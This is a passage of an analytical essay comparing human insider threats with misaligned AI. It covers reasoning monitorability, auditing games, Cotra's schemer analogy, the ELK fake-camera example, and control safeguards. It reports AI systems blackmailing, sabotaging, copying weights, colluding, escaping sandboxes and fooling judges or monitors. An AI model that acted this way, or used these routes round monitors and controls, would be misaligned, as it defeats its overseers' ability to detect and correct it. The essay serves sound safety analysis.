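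The evidence on written reasoning is mixed. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, whatever further training they have had. If so, the reasoning of more capable models could be a better guide to what they do. But Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at carrying out secret side tasks without being caught. The company considers this weak evidence that the model "may be harder to monitor". More capable models can presumably also do more without writing anything down, so an overseer would lose sight of simple misconduct first and complicated plans later. Much also depends on how developers train models. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, they may teach it to write such reasoning regardless of what it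 does, much as models learn to write whatever a weak judge prefers.

Nobody appears to have tested whether examining a model's activations becomes more or less useful as the model improves. A test would need to have the same auditors use the same tools to look for the same hidden aim in a series of increasingly capable models. Getting better at mathematics or programming does not obviously give a model control over its own activations. But a more capable model may represent ideas that its overseers have no label for, and a probe trained on human examples of deception could miss a kind that no human has tried.

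The auditing games also didn't test auditors less capable than the models they audited. Claude Haiku 4.5 was, if anything, more capable than the Llama models it audited, and the human teams were experts who knew more about auditing than the models they investigated. Researchers could study this gap now, because developers keep their old models. They could implant an aim in a new model, give an older model full access to the new one's weights, reasoning and training data, and repeat the game with older and older auditors until the auditors stopped finding the aim.

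## How far does the comparison with human insiders extend to superhuman AI?

Experiments in which weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems are still few and artificial, whereas organisations have spent decades supervising specialists whose work they could not follow. Using the methods that worked on disloyal employees is reasonable for a misaligned AI system about as capable as the people around it, but much less safe for superhuman systems, which outperform every human expert at the work they do.

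### The case for treating AI as an insider

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and they wrote the memorandum for the US government. They reduce official definitions of insider risk to two elements, authorised access and a later action, intentional or not, that can damage national security.

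AI models now have an insider's access. They run on the US military's classified networks, and the military's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. The NSA reportedly uses models that are not generally available to look for exploitable flaws in computer systems. In laboratory tests, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models that behave this way in contrived tests may not do so in real use.

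The comparison holds for the harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whether a person or an AI leaks it, but the same safeguards may not stop both. According to the memorandum, the government judges cleared staff against common standards, vets them continuously, monitors what they do on classified networks, and steps in when someone seems to be heading towards a harmful act. For AI, the memorandum proposes adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and controls that prevent harm even when a model evades the other two. It lists no AI equivalent of stepping in early with a troubled employee, perhaps because nobody knows what the warning signs would be in a model.

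Pistillo and colleagues argue more convincingly that there is a gap in the rules. Most US insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency could comply fully without ever examining its AI systems. This gap would need fixing even if the risks from AI systems and human insiders were quite different.

The comparison has already been useful at least once. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes checking an AI safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, against the British government's guidance on human insiders. The safety case assumed that the AI was misaligned and relied on monitoring and controls to catch it. But it did not consider that the AI might influence employees, teach a malicious employee new skills, or help someone else get into the company's systems, although people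 who work on human insiders routinely think about accomplices.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the analogy "precise", arguing that the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Childs might fit that description, since he said he was protecting San Francisco's network. Kerviel and Tipton don't, and Martin and Mercer think the most harmful insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. The survey also concludes that no test before deployment can detect this kind of misaligned agent, but only because it defines one as an agent that behaves correctly in tests, whereas real models have misbehaved in many tests.

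Martin and Mercer accept part of the comparison. They judge a person's trustworthiness by intentions, integrity, competence and consistency, and think that all of these except intentions apply fairly well to AI. They also expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones. An AI system works faster, its training data may include every known insider case, and people may find it hard to interpret because it is so unlike them.

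The agents that broke into Hugging Face had probably learned about Snowden too, and they still discussed their plans on a message board. Knowing how insiders get caught doesn't help a system that isn't trying to hide from people. But there is another reason to expect Martin and Mercer to be right in the long run. In the 30 sabotage cases that Moore and colleagues re-examined, nearly all the insiders had worried a colleague or supervisor beforehand, often by turning up late or losing their temper. An AI system can't turn up late for work and, as Martin and Mercer note, does not take out grievances on its manager. Overseers would have to learn a new set of warning signs, without the century of psychological research they have on people.

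### An eight-year-old hires a manager

Human insiders tend to be more capable than their overseers only on one subject and in one workplace. Childs knew San Francisco's network better than anyone, but a team was running it within days after he gave up the passwords. Consultants who had never worked with Tipton found his altered file. An employer who cannot follow a specialist's work can usually hire another specialist who can.

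A superhuman system might act in ways that no person could work out. The known cases of human insiders are weak evidence about this situation, both because no human is that capable and because the record leaves out any insider whose actions nobody could work out. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares preparing for AI vastly more capable than people to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials, and adds that this "barely feels like an analogy".

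Karnofsky also repeats an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money, and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where the child lives and goes to school. There are no CVs or references, so the child must choose based on an interview or trial task that the child designs.

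Cotra sorts the applicants into three types:

- Saints sincerely want to help the child.
- Sycophants want the child's approval, and will get it by hiding bad news if that works.
- Schemers have plans of their own and behave well until they are in control.

Suppose the child asks each applicant to explain how they would run the company, and picks the one whose answer sounds best. A saint may give a good answer, but a sycophant will say whatever the child likes, and a schemer will work out what a saint would say. A harder test wouldn't help if the child also marks it. The money may be gone before the child is old enough to see the mistake.

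In Cotra's analogy, the applicants stand for the different models that training could produce, and the child stands for the people who decide which behaviour to reward. Kerviel's last manager had no specific trading experience and so was in a similar position to the child, but a milder one, because the bank employed many people who did understand trading.

Some of the analogy's pessimism comes from its assumptions. The child hands over everything at once, whereas a company can give an AI system one small job and see how it does. A real heir would also have courts, banks and accountants, who can ask questions without the manager's permission. Developers have better evidence than a candidate's references, because they can test many copies of a model and examine earlier versions that were less capable than the developers themselves.

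In another respect, Cotra's comparison understates the overseers' disadvantage. The child will grow up and may be as capable as the manager in ten years, while people supervising AI systems can expect the gap to widen over that time.

### A vault with a misleading camera

An overseer who cannot follow an insider's work can still check the results. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how that could fail too. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the footage alone.

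Footage of a diamond on its pedestal looks reassuring, and so does footage of a fake diamond or footage from a camera that somebody has tampered with. The system is searching for actions that lead to reassuring footage, so it could fake the diamond or tamper with the camera without having anything like a wish to steal.

The overseer could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, since a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

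They would rather ask the system. If it correctly predicted what a disabled camera would show, then in some sense it had worked out that the camera was disabled. So the overseer could train a second part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The difficulty lies in the training:

1. People can mark the reporter's answers only when they know what happened, so they train it on simple cases that they fully understand.
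2. One kind of reporter learns to say what the system has worked out about the diamond. Another learns to say what a person would believe after watching the footage.
3. In the simple cases people are never fooled, so the two reporters give identical answers and earn identical marks.
4. They differ only when a plan fools people. Then the honest reporter says that the diamond has gone, and the other says that it is still there.

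Training therefore does not directly favour the honest reporter. If the people marking the answers ever make a mistake, training favours the other reporter, which gives the same wrong answer and is marked correct.

The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked on the problem, later proposed a way round this in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The idea is to find the normal reason the diamond appears on camera (it is sitting in front of the lens), then check whether that reason still explains the picture after a new plan. An overseer could then notice that something was wrong without knowing how the theft worked. But somebody would first have to extract the reason from inside the model and state it precisely enough to test.

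Human insiders have falsified evidence too. Kerviel forged emails, and Tipton's altered file apparently matched the genuine one on basic comparisons. A telephone call to another bank exposed Kerviel's fraud at Société Générale because he couldn't control who answered. A system that could redirect the call or imitate the banker's voice would have passed that check. The vault example extends this kind of deception to every record the overseer might consult.

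The case is deliberately extreme because Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case. They allow that extra sensors might be enough in practice. AI systems have so far falsified evidence fairly crudely. The false entries that investigators found in the OpenAI agents' transcripts were small trials, and Google DeepMind's model fooled its judge by imitating the judge's own comments. Researchers noticed both, although in the second case they had the correct answers to compare with.

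### The reply that ability is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of a brilliant machine that people must keep in a box.

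In Narayanan and Kapoor's account of loss of control, AI systems first gain power by becoming more capable, and people then lose control of that power. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Many people who worry about superhuman AI assume that power will follow, so they concentrate on giving the system good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to prevent capable systems from getting that much power.

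They would do so with fairly ordinary safeguards, including least privilege, audits, monitoring, reversible actions, and automatic cut-offs that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to improve both deception and its detection.

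They also doubt that AI will get far ahead of people who use AI. Chess is an exception, since a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. But they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this. It argues that a large enough difference in intelligence matters even if nobody can measure small ones. It concedes that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. It also argues that the least cautious users will determine how quickly people come to rely on AI. For example, hospitals were slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used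 ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

The two camps agree more about safeguards than this exchange suggests. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of their opponents in advising people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current systems from controlling anything critical. The opponents agree that such safeguards can manage weaker systems, but expect the safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

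Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if, within a decade, somebody built and deployed AI that matched top humans at virtually everything. Their reply is therefore mainly a reason to think that a vastly superhuman insider will not arrive soon, and it offers much less help to an overseer who already has one. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where Pistillo and colleagues see the most pressing risk.

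### How both arguments fare against the record

The human cases mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on power. Snowden did his damage with access that the NSA had given him or failed to withhold, and a more skilled technician without that access would have done less. Ordinary failures, such as shared credentials and a publicly known flaw that had not been fixed, also contributed a good deal to the Hugging Face attack. People with the right software could check an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, even though it ran to 17 million lines.

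But insiders also use their skill to gain access. Schulte restored rights that his managers had taken away. OpenAI's agents started in a sealed environment and ended up with administrator accounts at two companies, partly by finding previously unknown flaws. Greater capability also helps a system get around efforts to keep it from gaining power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how organisations behave looks weaker still. They argue that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, and that one which took its orders too literally would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI's agents took the order to pass a test very literally, but the test continued after responders found them roaming the research network on 27 June. This is an imperfect counterexample, because the test was internal and OpenAI did eventually stop it and change its rules.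 But overseers of human insiders have also repeatedly failed to step in. Childs's manager did not confront him for fear of slowing down the network, and another supervisor told auditors to leave a currency trader alone in case he resigned. Organisations tolerate a lot from insiders whose work they need, and AI systems already do work that the organisations using them would struggle to replace.

The pessimists, on the other hand, cannot cite a case of a superhuman AI defeating its overseers. In every documented failure, the overseer faced a person, or AI agents that people could still understand afterwards. Most of these failures also involved some neglect, so they don't show what a careful overseer could have done.

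It is also unclear when AI will be beyond human judgement on work that a computer cannot mark. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that when they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Newer models may do better, but at the time people could still tell that the work wasn't good enough, even though similar systems were proving theorems that had defeated specialists for decades. An AI system can be superhuman at one part of a job and ordinary at another, so its overseer will need different safeguards for each.

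| Safeguard | AI at about human level | AI well above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on action | Work about as well as for people, if the job allows narrow access | Work only where the system cannot find a flaw in them, and don't cover people who act on its advice |
| Equally expert colleagues | People qualify but lack time, and other AI systems share blind spots | No person qualifies, and the overseer cannot be sure of the other AI systems |
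| Fear of punishment | Affects the people responsible more clearly than the AI | A system that expects to escape detection has little to fear |

### Limits on action

Least privilege is in some ways easier to apply to AI than to people. A company can give an agent access to one folder for ten minutes, then withdraw it, and repeat this a thousand times a day. An employee would find that insulting and probably look for another job.

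Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, notes in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* that companies restrict outsiders with fixed, automatic barriers, but rely on measures such as code review for their own engineers, who need much wider access. AI systems working inside an AI company may need an engineer's access while being as numerous as outsiders, which combines the difficulties of defending against insiders and outsiders.

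An AI system can also ask for more access. Martin and Mercer suggest that it might tell a manager that it cannot do its job otherwise. The NSA's administrators made such requests honestly, and officials who did not understand the work found the requests hard to refuse.

Separation of duties loses more of its effectiveness than least privilege does when applied to AI, even AI with human-level ability. Two dishonest clerks have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep quiet about it, but two copies of a misaligned model may pursue the same aim without communicating. A company that has one copy request payments and another approve them has therefore not really divided the task.

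A system well above human level may find a flaw in its limits that the less capable people who designed them missed. Simple physical limits are the most likely to hold. For example, a computer with no connection to any network cannot email a file, however capable its software is.

People will want at least answers from a superhuman system, and those answers can have effects. A system that may only answer yes or no to a single question can send one of two messages. Twenty such answers allow 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a page of text allows vastly more. The overseer can make the system safer by restricting its output, but this also makes it less useful.

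A system can also act through the access of someone who carries out its advice. An engineer might replace a component with one the system designed because the new one works better, even though she can't tell what else it does. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is less reassuring here than it seems, because the engineer isn't acting against her own interests as far as she knows. The same was true of the physicians who gave up correct diagnoses, since they believed they were deferring to a more accurate colleague.

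### Equally expert colleagues

When an AI system is about as capable as a human, an organisation can still find people who understand what the system has done, though they may have time to look at only a fraction of it. The organisation can also have AI systems check one another's work. Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different vendors for this, and compare it to relying on human colleagues to notice when one of them goes astray.

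However, human colleagues also overhear boasts and see who is in the office at midnight, and employees supply more than half of the tips that expose frauds. An organisation would have to tell an AI system to watch for such things and report them, and the system might not comply. When OpenAI's agents came across notes from other agents on the package service, more of them joined in.

Only another AI system could match a superhuman AI, and the overseer would need some reason to trust it. This is like Cotra's child hiring a second adult to supervise the first. If the child interviews both in the same way, the second will probably be the same sort of person as the first, and the child will then have to worry about both. Choosing the second adult in a different way would help somewhat, as would hiring someone who stood to gain by exposing the first. Two schemers might inform on each other if their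 plans conflicted, but they might also collude, and the child would have trouble noticing.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. A simple system is easier to trust because people can understand and test it thoroughly. It is also less likely to understand what it is overseeing, so it can more easily replace a guard who controls access than an expert colleague who reviews the work.

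### Fear of punishment

Audits deter an insider who has something to lose. A person who steals from an employer risks a career, a reputation and perhaps years in prison. Martin and Mercer point out that nobody has settled whether an AI system could be meaningfully accountable for its actions, or who should be accountable instead. When they discuss deterrence for AI insiders, they mean discouraging outsiders who might plant or manipulate the AI systems.

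The condition for deterrence shows how much depends on the penalty. An audit deters an insider when *pd*, the chance that the employer both checks and detects a violation, is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*), where *g* is what the insider would gain and *L* what it would lose if caught. An AI system that cares only about finishing its current task may lose nothing by getting caught, other than the gain itself. Then *L* is zero and the condition becomes

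*pd* ≥ *g*/*g* = 1.

Only the certainty of being caught would deter such a system. An employer can still use audits to find and undo the damage, but can't expect them to deter the system.

Retraining resembles punishment, but it changes how the model behaves from then on whether or not the model feared it. This is better for an overseer than a threat, and employers have no equivalent because they cannot edit an employee's character. However, retraining acts only on behaviour the overseer noticed, so it may also teach the model to do the same thing less visibly.

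A model with lasting aims of its own would have something to lose, because retraining might remove those aims. Cotra's schemers behave well during training for this reason, but only as long as they expect misbehaviour to be caught. They are deterred much like a dishonest clerk who knows that the auditors are coming. In the experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when its instructions described the task as a benchmark, although that doesn't establish that it feared anything.

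Greater ability weakens this kind of deterrence in two ways. A more capable system is harder to detect, which lowers *d*, and it may also gain more from the same access. Suppose a system would lose 9 if caught. If it could gain 1 by going undetected, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it could gain 81, the chance has to be 81/90, or 90 per cent. A system that could put itself permanently beyond its overseers' reach might gain so much that no realistic chance of detection would deter it.

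Threats can still work on the companies that build and use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want liability and regulation to make firms bear the cost of accidents, and a firm that expects to pay for the damage has reason to limit its agents' access and read its alerts. But if a system is well above human level, a careful firm might do both and still be unable to tell whether the system is loyal. A heavy enough fine would then give the firm a reason not to use the system at all.
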